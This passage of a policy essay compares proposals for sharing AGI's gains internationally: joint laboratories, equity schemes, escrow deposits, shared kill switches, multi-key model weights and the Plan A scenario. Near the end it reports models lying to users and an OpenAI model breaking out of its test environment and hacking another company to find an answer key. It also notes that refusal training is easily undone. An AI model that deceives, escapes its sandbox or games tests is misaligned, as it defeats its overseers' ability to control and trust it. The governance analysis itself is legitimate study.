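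| China | Possible co-founder | Presumably outside | Not a founder, but invited to buy in | May buy shares, perhaps up to 20% |

### One laboratory and a worldwide ban

MAGIC depends on the ban, under which members would forbid anyone to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times that number. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would refuse any above the limit. Governments would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of such a moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that governments would have to keep lowering the limit as programmers learned to do more with less computing power.

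The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and cut off from the internet. It would begin with narrow systems that answer scientific questions, such as how to cure a disease, and move on to general ones only if it could show they were safe. Starting with narrow systems would help with sharing, since nobody can take back a cure once others have it.

General AI would later bring much larger gains, which members would have to divide. Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing them and no voting rule, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the scheme. The United States and China would probably argue most about the voting rule. They could be outvoted every time if each country had one vote, but together they could decide almost everything if votes were weighted by contribution.

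Every country could join, but researchers would need expertise and a security clearance, so most members would observe the ban without seeing the research. According to *Taking control* (2023), the laboratory would also help prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. Each member would stop its own development immediately in return for an unspecified share of the gains later.

### What "CERN for AI" has come to mean

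People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for at least three things. Bostrom means a joint AGI project run by Western allies or by the whole world, CFG means a European laboratory, and the European Commission has applied the comparison to looser programmes.

CFG estimates that its laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, member countries and selected companies, and some from licensing technology and renting out computers. The laboratory would be a joint undertaking, a kind of EU body that governments and companies can run together. CFG's earlier report, *CERN for AI*, recommends one main site for researchers and up to five others for computers. Some founding members would come from outside the EU, and later members could join at different levels. The plan does not restrict other developers, so the laboratory would have to compete with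 them. It could make Europe less dependent on foreign AI, but it would give Europe no claim on the gains of a leading American or Chinese developer.

The European Commission's own "CERN for AI" is RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes RAISE's first five calls for projects. Science|Business's *The European Commission is playing with words* objects that the Commission uses CERN's name for initiatives that fall far short of a shared research centre.

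By December 2026, European governments were paying for several approaches. In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). In July the EU invited bids for up to seven very large computing centres. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion of the advertised €30 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, prefers competition to a single laboratory. It offers up to ten teams as much as €25 million each, and up to three will remain after two years (SPRIND, *What if the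 next frontier lab was yours to build?*).

The closest project to CERN is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026, and it will combine public computing power with private investment, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory with private commitments of €800 million over five years. It should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion of initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That is about 3 per cent of what CFG thinks its laboratory needs in three years. A non-profit pays no dividends, so the seven countries will have to take their returns as research, trained people or access to the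 results.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's project would be far larger. He expects the biggest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project to pay for runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. With such a large lead, the project could slow down at dangerous moments. It would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

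The founders would be the United States and eight others. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with the Americans, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany make essential parts of the chip supply chain. The equity would be split as follows. The last column assumes that the paying owners also cover the tenth that the project gives away:

| Owner | Equity | Votes | Share of a $1 trillion cost |
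|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes | $578 billion |
| Eight other founders | 15% | Yes | $167 billion |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10%, free | Unclear | Nothing |
| Other governments, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Governments only | $256 billion |

Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The United States would gain other countries' money and engineers, and a secure supply of chips. If it refused to join, its allies could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but thinks governments would act differently if they believed superintelligence was close. The threat of losing Dutch chip-making machines might worry Washington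 more than EFAI's first billion euros would.

### What the smaller founders can block

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds the system, setting limits on its values, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

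Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new system. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand agree, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany think the system is unsafe. The proposal fails because only five founders support it and six are needed. If any one of the four objectors gave in, it could pass. The countries with the most leverage over chips can therefore block a major decision only if they stay together.

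The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the condition about founders and requires only two thirds of the votes. If the eight smaller founders hold equal shares, the four objectors have 7.5 per cent of the equity between them. Whether they can stop the same proposal then depends on who owns the rest:

| Who holds the remaining 33% | American share of votes | With its four supporters | Result under the draft treaty |
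|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the 23%, and the free 10% carries votes | 52% | 59.5% | Passes if other countries add 7.2 points |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the free 10% carries votes | 67.5% | 77.3% | Passes even if every other country objects |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the free 10% carries no votes | 77.6% | 88.8% | Passes even if every other country objects |

Companies' shares carry no votes, so each share a company buys raises the American percentage of the votes. The United States has two thirds of the votes by itself when voting shares make up 78 per cent or less of the total. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could then rewrite it alone. The condition about founders is the smaller countries' main protection, and they would be unwise to sign without it.

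Even with that condition, the eight could not block an ordinary decision. The list of major decisions does not include starting a larger training run, though a separate safety policy, which would need a two-thirds majority, might limit such runs. The eight also could not pass anything themselves, because everyone except the United States holds at most 48 per cent combined.

MacAskill wants fixed vote shares. MacAskill and Hadshar explain that advanced AI could let a country multiply its population very quickly, perhaps with digital citizens, and that such a country would soon outvote all the others if votes were allocated by population.

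### The offer to countries outside

A non-member country can be in good standing if others can verify that it has kept below the training limit, and if it has not attacked members, including by hacking. It would get cheap but restricted use of the project's systems and the right to trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

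The free tenth of the equity would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and all of the roughly 190 countries in the world qualified, each would receive about $260 million plus $6 for every inhabitant.

China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would own about 0.9 per cent of the project. In the earlier example of a prize that multiplies wealth a thousandfold, a country that values wealth logarithmically would accept that share only if it put its chance of winning the race below about 32 per cent. China could also buy some of the 23 per cent of shares on sale, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make this easier. But only members could buy the most advanced chips, so as a non-member in good standing, China would give up its own frontier systems and the means of starting again. It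 would receive its dividends from a project run by its rival.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom's design starts from the present arrangement, in which companies build AI under government regulation and some sell shares to the public. He would open ownership much further, including to strategic rivals, and protect the owners better. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If the American government preferred one, it could subsidise that company, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips.

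Owners would receive profits and votes in different proportions. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each and equal rights to profit. Suppose a company has 900 million shares in the first class, 99 million in the second and 1 million in the third. A foreign state that bought 200 million first-class shares, the most that a 20 per cent limit would allow, would get a fifth of the profits and 7 per cent of the votes. The owners of the third-class shares would have 35 per cent of the votes while owning a thousandth of the company. Bostrom suggests reserving the stronger shares for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, and giving some of the strongest to the company's founders.

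A rival that buys shares at the market price pays cash now for a chance of a large gain later. This is useful insurance against losing the race, but the leader gives up nothing. The host state also does well without owning any shares, because it taxes the company's profits. At the present American rate, the American government would receive 21 per cent of the profit before tax, while a foreign state that owned a fifth of the company would receive at most 15.8 per cent. Bostrom recognises that foreign governments might prefer an Intelsat arrangement for this reason.

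He also accepts that shareholding would not at present persuade rivals to give up their own projects, because the host state could still refuse to let the company sell them its best systems. He thinks it might reduce their urgency a little, and might be enough to persuade them to stop if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

### Rivals that own each other's shares

Bostrom points out that investors who fear one company will win everything can buy shares in all the contenders. Rival companies could similarly insure themselves by owning shares in one another. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for this, but the race models give an idea of its effect, because a shareholding works like a payment to the runner-up. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the winner reached full safety if it gave its rival 42 per cent of the prize.

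When two companies own shares in each other, the loser's outside shareholders receive a smaller fraction of the winner's gains than the size of the stake suggests. Suppose that A and B each own a quarter of the other, and that A wins a prize worth 1 while B earns nothing. B is entitled to a quarter of A's value, but A owns a quarter of B, so some of that money returns to A. After both claims are settled, A's outside shareholders have 0.8 and B's have 0.2. If each company owns a fraction *h* of the other, the loser's outside shareholders get *h*/(1 + *h*). To give them 42 per cent, each company would have to own 71 per cent of the other, and outside shareholders would then control neither company. The shareholders could avoid this by swapping shares among themselves, so that A's owners held 42 per cent of B and B's owners held 42 per cent of A.

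Some owners already have stakes in competing companies. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and builds its own models, and Google has a stake in Anthropic. Bostrom cites a finding that three large fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25 per cent of the votes in America's 500 leading listed companies. These stakes have not visibly slowed the race. Most are well below 42 per cent, and managers, who choose the pace, usually earn more when their own company wins. Common owners might also reduce price competition, so regulators would have good reason to object.

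A swap between the United States and China would require each government to let the other's investors hold stakes in its leading laboratories. American officials can already block a foreign purchase on security grounds, or limit the buyer's votes and access to information.

### Leaks, slowness and exclusion

A joint project has more people who could leak its secrets than a national one. Bostrom doubts that an international civilian laboratory could keep its code and models safe with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection. Hausenloy and colleagues, however, point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team there, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. MacAskill's proposed smaller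 group of intelligence partners would reduce the risk, but it would exclude most of the world from the research.

Treaties also take time. MacAskill concedes that a coalition would be more bureaucratic than a single government and might fall behind. He proposes that a few founders agree first and invite others later, as Intelsat's founders did. The companies in Bostrom's design already exist and need no new treaty, which is the best argument for it if AGI is only a year or two away. But the protections for foreign investors would still need new laws, which the United States probably could not pass quickly.

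All four designs leave poorer countries with little influence. MacAskill calls his list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one nation from deciding alone. Bostrom responds by comparing two kinds of ownership on the Gini index, where 1 means that a single person owns everything. He puts world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92, and a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else at 0.96, so both are extremely unequal. He adds that governments, pension funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. This would probably be little consolation to an African government short of money for hospitals, which would gain more from the free equity in MacAskill's plan.

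### Who controls the project

MacAskill and Hadshar expect several democracies to restrain one another. They do not trust a company to control AGI, because company boards were not designed to govern political power and a chief executive could ignore the board once the company's systems were strong enough. They expect the government to take over a private project anyway, hastily and without involving other countries. A reader of their essay objected that democracies are untested too, since no elected leaders have ever had the chance to seize so much power so quickly.

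Bostrom sees the separation of company and government as a safeguard, because each has power that the other must take into account. This works only while the government respects the company. He relies on promises not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares, and on keeping data centres and intellectual property abroad. Above all, he relies on influential shareholders, who would lose money if the state took the company. Multinational firms do something similar when they take prominent local families as partners in countries with weak courts.

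This last protection gives foreign shareholders little security. A government that wanted the company's profits could seize only the foreign shares, leaving its own investors no poorer. Even countries with strong courts sometimes act against foreign-owned assets. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. They had grave reasons, but a Chinese official deciding whether to invest heavily in an American AGI company would surely take the freeze into account.

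### Would the shares survive a power shift?

The four questions from bargaining theory have different answers for each design. Members of the European laboratory are unlikely to become much stronger than one another, so the stronger side is an outsider that pulls ahead.

| | Does the share arrive before the power shift? | Who holds it afterwards? | What would taking it back cost the stronger side? | Does the stronger side still gain by keeping the deal? |
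|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Some scientific results | The laboratory and its host state | Probably a renewed race | Only while other countries could restart their programmes |
| European CERN for AI | Yes, as computers and skills | Europeans | An attack on Europe | It has made no deal |
| Intelsat for AGI | Shares and votes, but few profits | The United States and the other founders | Half the computers, and chip supplies | While it needs the allies' chips and engineers |
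| Open Global Investment | Shares, which owners can sell early | Mostly the host state's courts | Assets abroad and investors' trust | While the company needs foreign capital |
| Rivals' cross-shareholdings | Shares | The courts of each company's country | Its own stake in the loser | Hardly, once the loser's shares are worthless |

Cross-shareholding, in which rival AI companies own shares in each other, could work within one country, since the government would still be stronger than the winning company and could enforce the contract. Between countries, each side could deter the other from seizing its shares by threatening to do the same. But if the American company won outright, American-owned shares in the Chinese company would be worth very little, so China's threat to seize them would do little to protect its own shares in the American company.

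The Intelsat design is the most deliberate attempt to deter seizure. If the United States became certain of winning any dispute, it would keep to its 52 per cent only if seizing everything would destroy more than 48 per cent of the project's value. MacAskill puts half of the project's computers on the other founders' territory, and adds shared kill switches and divided model weights. At first, losing half the computers would destroy close to that much value. But the United States could build more computers, and its own AI might in time replace its allies' machines.

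The treaty is also temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of the first AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill and Hadshar favour an interim arrangement because people will understand the problem better later and will have AI to advise them. Intelsat's smaller members gained from a similar renegotiation because the American lead was shrinking. The founders of an AGI project, by contrast, would renegotiate just after the largest power shift since the treaty began, when the United States would have half of the computers, a veto over every change and perhaps little further need of partners.

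## Technical and legal means of holding a stronger party to a division

The strongest founder of a joint AGI project could reassure the others by binding itself to their agreement while it still needs their help. It could do this through laws, control over hardware, or AI systems that refuse to break the agreement.

Patell and Guest study whether the United States could credibly promise "restraint", meaning that it would not threaten another country's survival even if its AI made that easy. Restraint offers rivals less than a share of the gains, but every share depends on it, because a state that can overrun its rivals can also take back whatever it gave them. The promise has to overcome the two problems mentioned earlier, that growth can make today's penalties trivial and that leaders' aims can change.

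### What a promise has to cost

A government can try to prove that a promise is sincere by accepting some loss. In Patell and Guest's model, the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a rival must decide whether to attack first. The rival does not know whether the US government is restrained and would gain nothing by trampling it, or aggressive and would gain from doing so. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a war now, and an aggressive government would gain 50 by trampling the rival later.

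| Kind of cost | What the government does | Example | Effect on the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Pays now, whatever happens later | The expense of mobilising troops | No reassurance |
| Instalment | Pays later, whatever happens | Running a military base abroad | No reassurance |
| Tying hands | Pays later, but only if it breaks its word | A public promise | Reassurance if the loss would be at least 50 |
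| Reducible | Pays now and recovers the money if it keeps its word | A deposit with a third party | Reassurance if the deposit is worth at least 50 |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government has more to gain from avoiding the war. A restrained government would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid it. An aggressive one would accept up to 60, because it would also gain 50 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the government bear the cost. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

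Tying hands and posting deposits can work without revealing what kind of government the rival faces, because a large enough penalty would make even an aggressive government keep its word.

Breaking a public promise probably carries a much smaller penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, although they cite a survey experiment that found some evidence that voters would. Foreign governments usually punish a cheating state in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.

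A deposit is more concrete. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand assets to an independent third party and lose them if it broke its word. Patell and Guest see three problems:

- **When to return the deposit.** If the third party gives it back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until the day after. One remedy is to return it only some years after the United States reaches an agreed level of AI, which would give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.
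- **How large to make it.** A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a year's American output. If the economy grew fiftyfold, it would be about 0.06 per cent. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical objects.
- **How to protect it.** A state strong enough to trample its rival could probably also seize the deposit. If the third party could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, the aggressor would have to strike both targets at once.

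Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise would be hard to make if the rival were certain that America would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, though great political effort and technical breakthroughs might make it possible. The task is much easier if the rival has the doubts discussed earlier. Suppose the rival thinks being trampled would be ten times as bad as a war now, so it attacks if it puts the chance of being trampled above 10 per cent. If it is sure that America will gain the advantage, America must convince it that the chance of abuse is below 10 per cent. If it sees only an even chance that such an advantage is possible, and an even chance that America would then gain it, it will hold back as long as it thinks the chance that America would abuse the advantage is below 40 per cent.

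### Laws that slow a leader down

Domestic law could make a sudden attack harder to order. An American president who uses force without prior approval must tell Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. But officials argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and that those on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Bills to tighten the rules failed in 2014, 2021 and 2023. The 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an AI-directed first strike that used no soldiers and lasted a few hours.

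The reporting rules for secret operations are even looser. The president can limit notice of a covert action to eight members of Congress, or give notice afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have long interpreted differently. Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline for notice and a ban on using the Pentagon's most secretive reporting rules for weapons derived from AI. They warn that new rules could alarm a rival, which might conclude that such weapons were close.

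Laws like these take little to enact and are visible, and a president who broke them would face trouble at home. But they would work only while Congress and the courts were willing to confront a president who had just won an enormous advantage. A law that gave a rival part of the profits from AI would be weaker still, because a later Congress could undo it, as with Sanders's fund.

### Removing the power to cheat

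A foreclosure guarantee goes further than a penalty because it makes the abuse difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that lacked the ability to design decisive weapons. Patell and Guest point out that such abilities tend to appear as systems become more generally capable, so developers would have to find and remove them. Even a system that did only ordinary science could make discoveries with military uses. The rival would also have to be sure that the United States had no secret system without these limits.

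The stronger party could instead build the guarantee into its weapons. In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disarmed itself on entering a rival's airspace. American nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but the government holds the codes. To trust active shields, a rival would have to know that they made up most of the American arsenal and that nobody could fool their sensors. Each side would also have a reason to propose a trigger that it secretly knew how to defeat.

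A third approach is to make the punishment automatic. If sensors detected an American first strike, for instance, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions on Iran would then return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. They returned in September 2025. But the automatic penalty applied only to Iran, and the United States, by far the strongest party, had left the agreement in 2018 without triggering any penalty.

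### Computers that someone else can stop

Chips are an unusual deposit because their owner can keep using them remotely. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control. The United States would never need them back, so the return date would no longer matter. Governments could also share control of the chips or the model weights.

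| Device | What works today | What exists only as a design | How a much stronger party could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in partner countries | Companies use foreign data centres remotely | Letting the host destroy them if the owner breaks a treaty | Build more at home, or seize the site |
| Shared kill switches | Devices that run only software with a valid digital signature | A lock that withstands the state that owns the chip | Disable the lock, or make chips without one |
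| Weights that need several keys | Splitting a key among several holders | Hiding the weights from whoever runs the computers | Copy the weights while the system is running |
| Limits built into chips | Prototypes for monitoring how chips are used | Tamper-proof limits on training or dangerous uses | Use unmonitored chips, or reach the same result through permitted work |

Relying on foreign data centres would require a large change in where companies build, since almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The host country would also gain power of its own. The online post *5 plan a scenarios* notes that if all the computers stood on one shared site, physical control of that site would itself become worth competing for.

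An owner that lost half of its computers would lose less than half of the prize if it could replace them. In the earlier example, a party with a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight kept to an equal split only if breaking it would destroy at least 44 per cent of the prize. Suppose the prize is a yearly income of 1, proportional to computing power and worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Losing half the computers for a year then reduces the prize by 0.5, or 5 per cent. The loss reaches 44 per cent only if the owner needs about 20 years to rebuild. A year's delay would do far more harm in a close race, which is another reason why this kind of deposit works best between near-equals.

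A kill switch can work wherever the chips are, if they are built to stop unless they regularly receive a coded message from another government. If several governments held the switch, they would have to decide how many of them must agree to use it. Suppose there are eight, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of cutting off the chips by mistake or for unrelated reasons. If any one of them can do so alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is about 8 per cent a year, and more than 50 per cent over nine years. If four must agree, wrongful shutdowns become rare, but the stronger party can disable the switch by bribing or threatening five of the eight.

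Several governments can also share the key to an encrypted copy of a model's weights. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government receives one point on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three points determine it and reveal the key, but two points reveal nothing about it. The organisation that manages the internet's address system similarly protects its master key by requiring at least three of seven officers to take part. A project that required six of nine key shares could enforce MacAskill's six-founder rule without relying on a vote.

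If the agreement broke down, the other holders could withhold their parts of the key, making the stored copy of the weights useless. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that a developer could extract them from secure hardware much more easily than an outsider could. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training can run on a few, so a party that kept a copy could still use it after losing most of its computers.

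Chips could also enforce narrower rules, such as allowing existing models to run but blocking the training of stronger ones. One such scheme, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, may take several years to develop, according to its designers. Barnett thinks chip monitoring still has to move beyond prototypes and demonstrations before it can withstand attacks by governments. If nobody trusted the monitoring, states could turn their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the income the chips earned.

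### Plan A: computers that a rival can destroy

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, combines several of these devices in a scenario called Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast.

Plan A also divides some of the gains from AI. Developers publish their research, and companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. Other countries that accept the rules get data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would control the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones and let each other's inspectors audit the data centres. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment could be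 ready in one to two years, which is more optimistic than Barnett's estimate.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, explained how it would work if the agreement broke down. The United States would put its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would put its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular codes from the rival government. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the computers that the other had added since signing it. Kokotajlo wants this to be so expensive that nobody would do it over a tariff, but with so few casualties that it would not start a world war.

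According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, if neither side dared to do it, the world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the pause began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase would make a runaway acceleration of AI research about five times as fast. An acceleration that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The time left to answer a secret breach would shrink, as in Gan's model of a pause.

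The threat of destruction also protects a cheat better than it protects the cheat's victim. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that launches missiles can expect missiles in return. Under Plan A, a state that punished a breach by destroying the cheat's computers could expect to lose its own. China would lose the most relative to its rival, because each country would keep only the computing power it had before the agreement, which it would have held in safe storage:

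| Share of the world's computing power | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the agreement in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| After both sides destroy the new computers | 80% | 8% | 12% |

If the agreement ended, China would keep the published research, which nobody can take back, but its computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The United States could therefore guess that China would hesitate to end it. Both sides might also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly rebuild the data centres, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of their economies.

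Kokotajlo accepts that a determined American president might gamble that rivals would not carry out their threats. He thinks that if rivals were not frightened enough to act, the risk they faced would probably be moderate, and the world would have gained several years. Forethought would prefer to halt chip production and let software improve slowly, which would leave much less extra computing power to fight over. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. His team estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A.

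Other critics doubt that governments would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Canada and Mongolia have interests of their own, and that deliberately exposed data centres invite seizure or a hasty strike during a false alarm. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would argue about whether a research project had broken the rules. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also destroy everyone's computers to get ahead. A co-author of the plan replied that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than the present situation.

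### AI systems as enforcers

Several of these schemes fail because someone must choose to punish a breach. Forethought suggests removing that choice as the danger grows, by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. In Plan A, governments would go further around 2040 by giving fully trustworthy AI control of their nuclear weapons, while people continued to make ordinary policy. An AI enforcer would have no voters or shareholders to protect, but nobody could stop it from acting on a false alarm.

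AI could also prevent a breach by refusing to take part in it, an approach researchers call treaty-following AI. Developers already write specifications of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. A specification could include respect for other countries' sovereignty, so that a model would refuse to help a general with a surprise attack. The same method could protect a division of income, for example if a system that ran a company's accounts refused to hide profits owed to other countries.

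Training like this works only partly. Users can fairly easily find requests that defeat a model's restrictions, and some models lie to their users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company while looking for an answer key.

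The main objection is that whoever trains the system can alter it, and better training would not change that. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. A rival might inspect a treaty-following system, find nothing wrong and still not know whether an altered copy existed. Rivals could each train systems to watch the other's, but that would help only with systems they knew about. A government could also use a treaty-following system to build a successor that ignores the treaty.

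To close this last gap, an AI system would have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same commitment. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely hard to achieve and dangerous if it worked, because people reduce the risk of accidents partly by correcting an AI's goals. A commitment that a superpower could not undo would also preserve any mistakes in the treaty.

If engineers solved these problems, an agreement could last far longer than any treaty so far. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that institutions run by AGI could pursue fixed goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Human officials die, change their minds or forget what their predecessors intended, but an AI institution could store its goals in many digital copies, correct errors and consult an unaltered version of itself about a disputed clause.

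Their scenario depends on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to create such an institution and making it strong enough to defend itself. To hold a dominant state to its promises, the institution would need more force than that state. Rivals would therefore have to arm it before any of them became dominant, without being sure whose side it would take.
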